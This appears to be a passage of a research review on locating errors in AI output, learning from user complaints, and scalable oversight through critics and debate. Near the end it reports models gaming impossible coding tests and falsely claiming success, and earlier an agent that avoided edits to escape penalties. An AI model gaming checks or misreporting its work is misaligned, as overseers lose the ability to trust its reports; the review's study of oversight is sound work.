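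Most ProcessBench problems have a short final answer, which a model may know or be able to work out. Pandit and colleagues wanted a test closer to research mathematics, where the output is a proof. They took 80 recent olympiad problems and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions. Experts then spent more than 500 hours judging 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, with the official solutions at hand.

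The table uses the same kind of score as ProcessBench. The models either named the first error directly or labeled every step. If they labeled every step, the first step they labeled as wrong counts as their answer. For the verdict, a solution counts as right only if every step is right.

| Model | First error, asked directly | First error, after labeling every step | Verdict on the whole solution |
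|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 75.7 | 89.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 60.6 | 64.8 | 83.7 |
| o3 | 57.3 | 60.6 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 62.8 | 85.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.3 | 38.6 | 73.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.3 | 11.9 | 33.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.5 | 7.3 | 28.2 |

Every model was much better at judging whether a proof contained a mistake than at locating the first one. Labeling every step helped most of the stronger models, perhaps because it made them examine each step more closely.

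The weaker models failed because they accepted nearly every proof. Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.0 on ProcessBench but only 2.5 here. Its two published averages imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct proofs and located about 1% of the first errors. Process reward models also did badly. One with 72 billion parameters scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 here.

The models that found the most errors were roughly the ones best at solving such problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a verifier may need some minimum ability to solve them. They also report that models judged more of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly, and take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. This is weak evidence, because a model that accepts all its own steps gets the same score for checking as for solving. A higher checking score means only that the model rejected more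 wrong steps than correct ones.

### When the reference solution didn't help

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) found in *LLMs cannot spot math errors* that models struggled to locate the first error even with a reference solution. On solutions from PRM800K, GPT-4o located 39.3% of first errors without the reference and 43.7% with it. Strong models no longer struggle this much. Without a reference, o1-mini located 83.5% of first errors in ProcessBench solutions to problems from the same collection, although those solutions were about half as long.

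Some of the study's other results may have held up better. A reference solution helped little if it used a different method from the solution under review. When Llama 3.1 405B first rewrote the reference to follow the flawed solution's method, its accuracy on PRM800K rose from 39.5% to 47.9%. A model specialized in mathematics got worse with this approach. Its rewritten solutions often kept the original error and added false steps later to reach the right answer.

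Srivatsa and colleagues also found that where models located an error depended on its type. The models showed no consistent bias in locating calculation slips, but when the error was a misunderstanding of the question, they tended to mark a step well after it occurred.

### Where an error begins and where it shows

A reader may first notice a problem at a later step than the one that caused it. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about how the insulin-producing cells of a ten-year-old boy with signs of type 1 diabetes came to be damaged. Step 2 of the solution commits to a cause without enough support. Steps 3 and 4 make plausible statements about genes and the immune system. Step 5 then mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", although furosemide is a drug and beta cells produce insulin. An automatic verifier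 that checked the steps in order marked step 5, but the reasoning first went wrong at step 2.

A forward verifier checks only whether the problem and the earlier steps support the current step. Wang and colleagues add a second check, whether the current step supports the next step. They prove that the first check alone can't always find the earliest break in the reasoning, because two solutions can pass it at every step and still get different results on the second check.

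The PRO method examines the steps where the two checks disagree more closely. It lists up to five steps where the error might have begun, rewrites each one, and tests whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency. A language model then uses the results to select the most likely origin.

PRO helped most on medical reasoning. With Qwen2.5-32B as the underlying model, it located 40.0% of the errors that Wang and colleagues had inserted, compared with 27.6% for a forward-only method. But it also accepted fewer of the correct solutions, 71.1% compared with 81.8%. On grade-school mathematics, the gain in located errors was at most six percentage points. In an artificial arithmetic task, the two methods were about equal on the shortest problems, but on the longest PRO scored 56.5 and the forward-only method 46.6. This suggests that an error's origin is harder to find when the error has more steps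 in which to spread.

Zhang and colleagues also found that later steps help a verifier locate the first error. When their verifier was given only the steps up to the one it was judging, it put the first error in the wrong place in 37.6% of cases. With the later steps included, this fell to 15.7%, largely because the verifier stopped marking unusual steps as errors when they turned out to be useful.

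A non-expert is probably more likely than an expert to mark the visible error, because people notice a problem when a statement conflicts with something they know or can check. Someone who knows only that diabetes involves insulin could object to step 5, but to object to step 2 they would have to know which causes the evidence supports. This is an inference, since Wang and colleagues tested automatic verifiers, not people, but the robot supervisors who intervened only after a robot had stalled or lost progress behaved similarly.

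Marking an error too late does more harm in training than marking it too early, because the steps before an early mark are still correct. Suppose the first error is in step 2 but the marker flags step 5. A method that rewards the steps before the marked error will reward the mistake in step 2, and a method that resets to step 4 will keep it.

### Flaws in research designs

Some flaws leave an experiment unable to support its conclusion, even if it follows its plan exactly and every statement about it is true. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice such flaws in *Tampered ML*. They took experiment designs from published machine learning papers and made a second version of each with one flaw, such as tuning one method more carefully than the method it is compared with. The edit typically changed 2% of the text.

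Models saw both versions and had to choose the sounder one. Each of the 1,858 pairs appeared in both orders, and a model got credit only if it chose the original both times. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of pairs, and Claude Fable 5 on 79.6% of those it answered. Ebadian and colleagues had removed pairs that were easy for some models, so these figures would be higher on an unfiltered set.

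Some models' choices depended heavily on the order in which each pair was shown. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the original about 66% of the time when each order was counted separately, but chose it in both orders for only 43% of pairs. In one example, a model criticized a proposal for leaving failures out of a win rate, then praised the same omission when the order was reversed.

These models often identified the flaw but gave it too little weight. They favored flawed designs that were more detailed or closer to common practice. On a harder subset, two models did better when told that one design contained a flaw, and better still when also told the type of flaw. An overseer who doesn't suspect a problem may therefore miss one that a direct question would reveal.

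Comparing two versions is also easier than marking one, because the difference between them shows where to look. Models were 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate when they scored each design on its own than when they compared designs one pair at a time. Opus 5 was still the most accurate, but it scored the original higher in only 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

Part of the models' error rate comes from the benchmark. Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of its pairs contain a real and consequential flaw, based on reviews of 210 pairs by people with graduate training in machine learning. When reviewers rejected a pair, they usually agreed that the edit had changed the method but thought the new version might be a legitimate alternative. The reviewers knew that one design in each pair had been altered, so the study doesn't measure how often people would find the flaws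 unaided.

### Three markers instead of one

If one marker is unreliable, several may do better together. Suppose three markers each name the right step 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The probability that at least two of them name the right step is

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

or 89.6%. With five markers, the majority would be right 94.2% of the time, and with enough of them it would almost always be right. An accuracy of 80% is plausible for well-prepared experts. All three markers would then agree on the right step 51% of the time, and the first three ProcessBench experts agreed on 48% to 53% of the flawed olympiad-level solutions that the benchmark kept.

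Real markers don't make their mistakes independently, because they have often learned the same things and a subtle error is hard for all of them. Suppose the three markers all miss the error in a certain share of solutions, err independently on the rest, and are each still right 80% of the time overall.

| Solutions whose error no marker can see | At least two of three are right |
|---|---|
| None | 89.6% |
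| 10% | 86.9% |
| 15% | 84.2% |
| 20% | 80.0% |

In the last row, the markers fail on exactly the same solutions, so a vote does no better than a single marker. If all markers miss the same 10% of errors, adding more of them can't raise the share found above 90%.

The results of Ebadian and colleagues show the effect with three models from different companies, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. On average, each model was right in both orders for 69.4% of pairs. At least two were right on 72.1%, compared with about 78% if their mistakes had been independent. A majority vote therefore improved on the average model by less than three percentage points instead of about eight. All three failed on 290 pairs, more than five times the number expected from independent mistakes. Some of these failures probably reflect faults in the benchmark, since reviewers rejected about a third of the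 pairs they checked from this group.

Repeated judgments from a single model may add even less. When Pandit and colleagues took a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgments by gpt-oss-20B, accuracy in labeling steps barely changed. Letting the model reason for longer before a single judgment raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9.

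## What users of deployed chatbots point out

In most of the experiments so far, researchers asked people to look for errors and gave them a way to mark what they found. People who use a chatbot for their own purposes aren't asked to do this, and after a bad answer they may complain, rephrase the question, or leave. Logs of real conversations show how often they complain and how much their complaints reveal about the errors.

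### How people react to a bad answer

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, studied LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. One of the three researchers read the first 300 conversations that went beyond a single exchange and noted every message in which the user reacted to the model's last answer. Excluding non-English and offensive conversations left 223, of which 77 contained feedback. The table shows the 101 cases of feedback found in them.

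| What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | "Was it like that?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and gives information about it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Points out an error and adds nothing | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Approves | "Thank you!" | 9 |

A second annotator reread some of the conversations. The two annotators agreed moderately well on which messages were feedback (Cohen's kappa of 0.65) and chose the same category for 79% of the messages they both identified as feedback.

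Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. In longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback, and praise was rare. Most of the 109 conversations came from a set in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback, which inflates the figure. But the other 34 were a random sample from WildChat, a log of people using GPT models for everyday tasks, and feedback was at least as common in them.

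### How many complaints are marks

Neither study counted marks. "Your second function is wrong" would be a mark, while "that's incorrect" is only outcome feedback. Marks presumably fall among the 18 cases that give information about the error, which also include full corrections. If so, at most 18 of the 92 complaints (20%) were marks of this kind. Some requests for clarification also question a particular claim, and counting all of them would raise the limit to 46%.

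Only about a third of the million conversations went beyond one exchange, so the 18 marks in 223 amount to fewer than three per hundred conversations overall.

In a 2026 paper, Don-Yehiya and colleagues classified complaints differently. Their category for feedback without correction includes every complaint that doesn't supply the fix, whether it locates the error or only expresses dissatisfaction.

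The paper's experiment with inserted errors also tested how much the type of complaint matters. Gemini 3 Flash wrote three short complaints about each error in the style of a hurried user. One only rejected the answer ("Nope"), one pointed to the problem ("I think the location is wrong"), and one supplied the fix. The table shows the percentage of errors that two models repaired.

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
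|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| What the problem is | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| How to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

The paper gives somewhat different rates elsewhere, but their order is the same. For the smaller model, the rate was about six percentage points higher with feedback that pointed to the problem than with a bare rejection, and another 15 points higher with feedback that supplied the fix. Pointing to the problem is close to a mark, although some of these complaints also name the type of error ("I think you mixed up cause and effect"). The complaints were always accurate, but real complaints may not be.

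### Finding complaints automatically

Training on complaints takes far more of them than anyone can label by hand, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the five categories to Mixtral, an open language model, and asked it to extract matching messages. The hand-labeled conversations contained 101 real cases of feedback. Mixtral returned 134 messages, of which 58 were real feedback (43% precision), and it put 38 of those 58 in the right category. It never used the category for errors pointed out without further information.

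The method returned 173,859 cases when applied to all the longer conversations. If its precision stayed the same, about 75,000 of them would be real. Don-Yehiya and colleagues consider many of the false positives debatable and possibly still useful.

When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini worked examples and had it sort messages into complaints, praise and everything else, it found 58% of the complaints, but only 30% of the messages it labeled as complaints really were. Some of the noise in training data labeled this way therefore comes from the model's errors rather than from the users.

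### Training on what users said

Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three small models on about 8,400 answers that had drawn approval. A human judge preferred their answers to the untrained models' in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons, but the untrained models had never learned to chat, so any chat data would have helped. For the largest model, GPT-4 preferred the trained version to the untrained one in 78% of comparisons. When the training data were random chat answers instead, the figure was 75%. Adding complaints to the training, with each counted against the whole answer, raised the 78% to 79%.

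Liu and colleagues tested whether knowing what a complaint says helps more than knowing only that the user complained. They took 20,000 requests whose answers had apparently drawn a complaint and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, either from the request alone or from the request, the old answer and the complaint. They then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new answers. They scored the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench, a set of longer, more detailed requests from real users. The table gives the scores for training on WildChat data.

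| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Old answers, with praise or complaint as a verdict | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew a complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

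Using the complaints gave the best results on the short questions but hurt results on the long ones, where Vicuna ended up worse than before training. With data from LMSYS, the complaints again lowered both WildBench scores, and on MT-Bench they helped only Vicuna.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench users already state what they want, so a model that has learned to infer unstated wishes follows their requests less closely. This fits their comparison of the new answers, in which a reward model preferred the answer written with access to the complaint 44% of the time when it was also given the complaint, but only 9% of the time when it was given just the original request.

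Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in 2026 that such judges undervalue feedback. They used Gemini 3 Flash to filter real complaints, and it classified only 47.9% as relevant to other people with the same question. For example, one user's complaint that a pasta recipe isn't vegan doesn't show what the next person wants. On 1,000 of the relevant complaints, Gemini 3 Flash resolved the issue 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it. Qwen3-8B resolved it 53% of the time with the complaint and 26% without it. When only the revision made with the complaint resolved the issue, an automatic judge chose that revision in just 34% of cases for Gemini and 54% for Qwen, often favoring more polished answers that still had the fault.

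The reply weakens the case against user feedback but doesn't settle it. "Resolved" means the revision did what the user asked, so it would count as a success even if the user was mistaken. A human annotator's verdicts on the real conversations agreed poorly with the automatic ones (a kappa of 0.24). The study also revised answers without training any model, so its results can't account for the WildBench losses.

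### Turning a complaint into marks

A model may be able to work out for itself which words a complaint refers to. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, let a model reread its answer with the user's next message in view. Each token then gets the weight

Aₜ = log [ p(yₜ | x, o, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

where x is the conversation so far, y the answer and o the next message. The weight plays the same part as δₜ in the formula for human marks. If the message lowers a token's probability from 60% to 15%, the weight is log 0.25, or about −1.4, and training makes that token less likely. In one example, a user asks for YES or NO, the model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user objects: "I said YES or NO only." The penalty falls on the words after "YES". When the next message has nothing to do with the answer, the weights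 stay close to zero.

Four small models were trained on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests, for example from 83.9% to 85.0% on following instructions and from 14.0 to 15.5 on hard mathematics and coding requests. Qwen3-4B improved on following instructions but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on the hard requests. When trained on unselected conversations instead, Qwen3-8B fell from 14.0 to 13.4 on the hard requests.

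The method needs no separate complaint detector, and users don't have to locate the errors. But the evidence that it penalizes the right words is limited to examples, and the model can't distinguish justified complaints from mistaken or malicious ones.

### Errors that nobody reports

Users can complain only about what they notice. For comparison with their own data, Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, in which annotators found 48 errors but only 11 cases of feedback. Users therefore gave no feedback on at least three quarters of the errors.

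The errors users don't report are unlikely to be random. Anyone can see that an answer is too long, in the wrong format or off topic, but someone who asks for a date because they don't know it can't tell that a fluent answer gives the wrong one. Complaints should therefore under-represent factual errors, and a model trained on them could become more agreeable without becoming more accurate. This is an inference, because none of these log studies compared the errors users reported with those they missed.

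Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, simulated an extreme case in which a small language model trained each night on the attempts from that day that its customers seemed to approve of. A second model selected these attempts by interpreting the customers' reactions. In customer-service tasks, the simulated customers saw the conversation but not the database, so they couldn't tell whether the agent had really changed a booking. The second model interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected were failures for which customers had thanked the agent.

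Customers' politeness caused trouble even when they knew the outcome. In a simulated shop, an earlier version of the second model misclassified messages like "thank you so much for trying" as approval. Three of five agents were trained on one to three such failures on the first night. They then stopped buying anything and never recovered.

Users also praise bad behavior. Liu and colleagues found that many of the LMSYS requests that drew praise were attempts to get around a model's safety rules, and that the praise served to encourage this.

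Some complaints are mistaken. Researchers can use logs to measure how often people object and how specific their objections are, but to learn how many objections were right, experts would have to check the answers, along with a sample of answers that drew no complaint. Measurements of expert markers suggest that the experts would still disagree about some cases.

### Rejected code

Coding tools collect reactions on a much larger scale, because they can record whether a developer accepts each suggestion, rejects it or does neither. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) cites a study in which developers rejected about 70% of GitHub Copilot's suggestions. A rejection is outcome feedback on the whole suggestion, but when the suggestion is only one or two lines long, there are few places where any error could be.

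The company behind the code editor Cursor trains on these reactions directly. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model gains by making a suggestion only when p exceeds 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes over the same amount of use, the number of accepted suggestions hardly moved (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mainly learned when to stay silent.

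Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that training Cursor's coding agent, Composer, on user reactions made its edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and users 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up. But at one point the agent also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

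In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), the reward during training comes from a language model that grades the suggestions, not from user reactions. Microsoft's developers used dismissals by users to compare finished versions. Dismissals also depend on things other than the code. When the developers stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again, without changing the model, dismissals per user fell by 22.4%.

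A rejection can also reflect taste. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined comments by CodeRabbit, an AI tool that reviews code. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments, but 42% of the rejected comments were valid and merely clashed with the developers' own practices. A missing reaction is ambiguous too. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats copying an answer as a sign of approval, but a user who doesn't copy an answer may still have liked it.

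Reviewers of larger changes can write down what is wrong, but often don't. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) looked at 654 rejected proposals to change a program's code, most of them from AI agents. Reviewers left no clear feedback on 67.9% of them, so a model trained on these rejections would usually have neither a location nor a reason to learn from.

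## Overseeing work that the overseer could not do

People often judge work that they couldn't do themselves. A diner who can't cook can tell that a dish is too salty, and an editor who has never written a novel can point to the chapter where the story stalls. If people can do the same for AI systems, location-only feedback could keep working after corrections have become impossible. The argument has four premises:

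1. Finding a flaw takes less skill than fixing it.
2. People will find the flaws that matter, with help if they need it.
3. The system in training can supply the fix once it knows where the flaw is.
4. Training against marks removes flaws and doesn't merely make them harder to notice.

The strongest form of the argument allows for markers who make mistakes. Agents have learned from marks that were often wrong, and a simulated supervisor that could barely walk trained a robot to walk well because the supervisor's judgment was good. But all four premises have to hold for the same flaws. For the system to learn to fix a flaw, someone has to notice it and the system has to be capable of fixing it.

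### Finding a flaw and fixing it

Some tasks are easier to check than to do. Suppose a system has to set each of 20 variables to true or false so that a long list of conditions all hold. One condition is "g is false, or f is true, or a is true". There are about a million combinations, and finding one that works can take a long search. But if an answer sets g to true and both f and a to false, anyone can see that it breaks this condition. Pointing to the broken condition marks the error without showing which of the three variables to change, and changing any of them might break another condition.

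This problem, known as 3-SAT, was one of the tests that Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, used to compare three abilities of the same language model:

- **Generating:** the quality of the model's average answer.
- **Judging:** the quality of the better of two answers, when the model's own scores decide which is better.
- **Critiquing:** the quality of the better of two answers, when the model criticizes both and a person or program decides how valid and serious the criticisms are.

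All three measure answer quality, so the gaps between them are easy to interpret. Suppose a model answers half of all questions correctly. Always choosing the better of two independent answers would raise that to 75%. If the model's scores raised it to 65% and its critiques to 60%, the gap between generating and judging would be 15 points, and the gap between critiquing and judging would be 5 points.

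The model was better at judging and critiquing than at generating, except on tasks it couldn't do at all. This supports the first premise. On 3-SAT and on summaries of short texts, however, the model judged better than it critiqued. Its scores reflected problems that were missing from its critiques, and for summaries this gap was no smaller in larger models. On addition and reading comprehension, the model critiqued better than it judged, probably because a program with access to the right answers checked the critiques.

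Marking where an error occurs requires more than judging whether an answer is right, and usually less than writing a critique. In 3-SAT, a critique only identifies a broken condition, so it is equivalent to a mark. The model was better at telling that a 3-SAT answer was wrong than at identifying the broken condition. The models that judged olympiad proofs had the same weakness.

Models that write critiques can also catch bugs that judging models miss. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained some models to judge whether a program contained a planted bug and others to write critiques. In the 10% of cases where the largest judging model was most confidently wrong, the critics caught the bug about 54% of the time.

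Some tasks are no easier to check than to do. Saunders and colleagues give the example of computing a hash, a short code that a fixed procedure derives from a file. The obvious way to check a hash is to compute it again, so anyone who can check it could have produced it. They also mention plans to address climate change, which raise complex economic questions that may require predicting the effects of climate change.

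Checking work can be harder than doing it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that language models often fail to refute subtly wrong programs for problems they can solve from scratch.

Flaws also become harder to find as models improve. Saunders and colleagues report that people found something to criticize in more than 85% of the weakest models' summaries but in less than 70% of the strongest models'. This was partly because the summaries were better, but even among summaries in which people had found a flaw, those from larger models were harder for a given model to critique. Human markers' skill does not grow to match this difficulty. Larger models' ability to critique their own summaries grew faster than the difficulty did, although the researchers saw no strong reason to consider this a fundamental trend.

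These comparisons are also between abilities of a single model, so they can't establish that a person will find flaws in the work of a much more skilled system.

### How much AI critics help

An AI critic might point out flaws that people can't find alone. People would then only have to recognize valid criticisms, which may be easier than looking for the flaws themselves. Saunders and colleagues asked contractors to list the flaws in summaries of short texts. Some contractors saw eight critiques written by a model, and others saw none. To test whether people found real flaws, the researchers had other contractors write misleading summaries, each with a flaw meant to be hard to spot. The table shows the results for these summaries.

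| | Without AI critiques | With AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Criticisms that the summary's author considered valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Contractors found more flaws with help, and the share of their criticisms that were valid hardly changed. But they still missed more than half of the planted flaws, and across all the summaries in the experiment, minor criticisms increased the most. The experiment also doesn't test oversight of work that the overseer couldn't do, because the contractors needed at most about ten minutes for a summary and could have written one themselves.

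McAleese and colleagues moved to a harder task, reviewing code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one. The researchers then trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques that people would rate highly. CriticGPT quotes parts of the program and comments on each, so its feedback includes a location, an explanation, and often a suggested fix.

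In one example, ChatGPT was asked to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". Its program checked whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT correctly flagged that this would also allow files in a folder such as "/safedir2", and suggested a safer check. But it also flagged that the program couldn't write to files, which is not really a flaw.

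Other contractors reviewed the code without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program, yet they caught substantially fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that the contractors wrote fewer comments. They also mention the difficulty of the bugs and gaps in the contractors' knowledge, for instance of particular code libraries.

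CriticGPT raised far more trivial or imaginary problems than people did. A critic that makes more claims catches more bugs but also invents more, so catching bugs doesn't by itself make it a good critic. People and CriticGPT working together struck a better balance. On code with bugs that people had previously caught, contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone, and their reviews contained fewer false alarms. Contractors working alone still had the fewest false alarms.

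The critic also found problems that people had overlooked in ordinary work. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which had nothing to do with code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second contractor gave ratings that low to only 6% of the answers that the first had called flawless. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, since the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

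The study came closest to testing work beyond the overseer's ability when it showed contractors two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one correct and one wrong, and gave them 20 minutes to choose between them without running the code. Critiques didn't significantly improve their choices. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution to each problem, whereas the critic made only one attempt at each critique. The researchers suspect that this imbalance explains the result, so a stronger critic, or one with more attempts, might have helped.

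McAleese and colleagues also acknowledge that a complex bug can be spread over many lines and may be hard to locate. A critic can explain such a bug in words, but a marker who can only highlight lines might have to highlight much of the program.

### Disagreeing with a system that is usually right

Someone who oversees a strong AI system usually knows that it is strong. If the system is right 75% of the time, a person who always agrees with it will also be right 75% of the time, without checking anything. Recchia and colleagues tested whether people could do better than that on two-choice questions about law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban.

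In their first study, 192 people recruited online each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. Participants started at 55% accuracy, barely above chance, and reached 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's direct answers.

Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions that the model had got wrong. When participants got one of these questions right, they had usually caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. In other cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation.

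The second study gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each and spent about 20 minutes per question on online research. For each question they saw an answer by GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. Experts later judged that only about 40% of the points on the lists were likely to help, so better guidance might have worked.

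After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports existing beliefs. A long wrong answer contains many true statements, and people may have become more confident each time they verified one. A marker who checks a proof line by line could make the same mistake.

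Another ten people answered the same questions without AI help and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants who had seen the model's answers. Two others scored 50% and 58%, and with scores this varied, ten people are too few to show that seeing the answers did harm.

An earlier study by Bowman and colleagues (2022) was more encouraging, because people working with a model did better than the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed its data and suspect that part of the improvement came from people answering the factual questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This works while people know things that the model doesn't, and that advantage will shrink as models improve.

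A short calculation shows why it gets harder to beat simple agreement. Suppose the system is right with probability p, and the overseer overrules a share a of its wrong answers and a share b of its right ones. With two possible answers, the overseer is right with probability

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

This is higher than p only if a/b is greater than p/(1 − p). If the system is right 75% of the time, the overseer must be more than three times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. The ratio must exceed 19 at 95% accuracy and 99 at 99% accuracy.

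A false mark does less harm than this, because it may only cause another attempt and doesn't replace a right answer with a wrong one. The participants chose between two answers and never had to point to an error, so the studies don't measure how well they would have marked errors. Both models are also old now. A stronger model might give better guidance, but its mistakes would probably be harder to notice.

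### An opposing critic

One way to make a confident answer less persuasive is to have a second AI system argue against it. This is the idea behind debate, a method of scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor can't fully check or produce). Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a simple form of debate in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model proposes a solution and argues for it, the same kind of model acts as a critic that may agree or disagree, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. The comparison condition, called consultancy, has no critic.

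The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The table shows how often each model solved the tasks by itself and how much the critic improved the judge's verdicts. The gain is in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing right solutions and wrong ones.

| Task | Strong model (solves) | Judge (solves) | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
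| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |

The puzzle results are unusually relevant because Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, yet judged solutions much better with a critic's help. The gain for Qwen3.5-122B is less certain because it fell to 7.3 points when the judge received a simpler prompt. In all three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected right ones about as often as before.

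Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for success. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the two pairings that didn't improve. With a critic present, gpt-oss-20B checked the solution itself in only 16% to 31% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, down from 67% to 82% without one. In the rest, it mostly summarized what the two sides had said. The two conditions are a plausible explanation, but five pairings are too few to establish them as a rule.

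Further rounds of argument made no difference, so a single critique seems to be enough, which would leave human overseers with less to read. But the judges in this study were AI models, and people might not check a critic's claims as carefully as the better judges did. The freelancers who received a list of things to check did no better than those who didn't.

Training with an opposing critic could also reward answers for being easy to defend rather than correct. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues imagine a debate about which word is most likely to come next in a document. A model might estimate the right word from thousands of faint statistical patterns that it can't explain, and training for debate could then favor another word that is easier to defend. The same could happen wherever pattern recognition works better than explicit reasoning.

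### What the learner can fix

AI models that critique work often suggest a fix, but someone who only marks errors relies on the learner to find one. This works better when the learner is already likely to produce the right step, which may be why resuming from the first mistake helped on simple puzzles but not on olympiad problems.

Saunders and colleagues found a similar limit with full critiques. Large models improved their summaries when they revised them using a critique, but small models gained little or nothing. Even for large models, the critique may not have been essential, because generating eight revisions without one and choosing the best worked at least as well.

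The limit also affects how long human marking takes. A learner that writes the right step once in a thousand tries needs about a thousand attempts. A program can check those quickly, but a person who takes six minutes to read each one would need 100 hours.

There is therefore a tradeoff between the second and third premises. A stronger learner can repair more of its mistakes, but those that remain are harder for people to find. Marks from non-experts are most useful where a flaw is easy to see and the learner could easily have avoided it.

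An overseer may be able to detect dishonest reporting even in work they could not do. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' tests on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Someone who can't program may still be able to establish that a program doesn't do what the report claims. The model can then correct the report by admitting failure, which requires no new programming skill.

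### Removing flaws or hiding them

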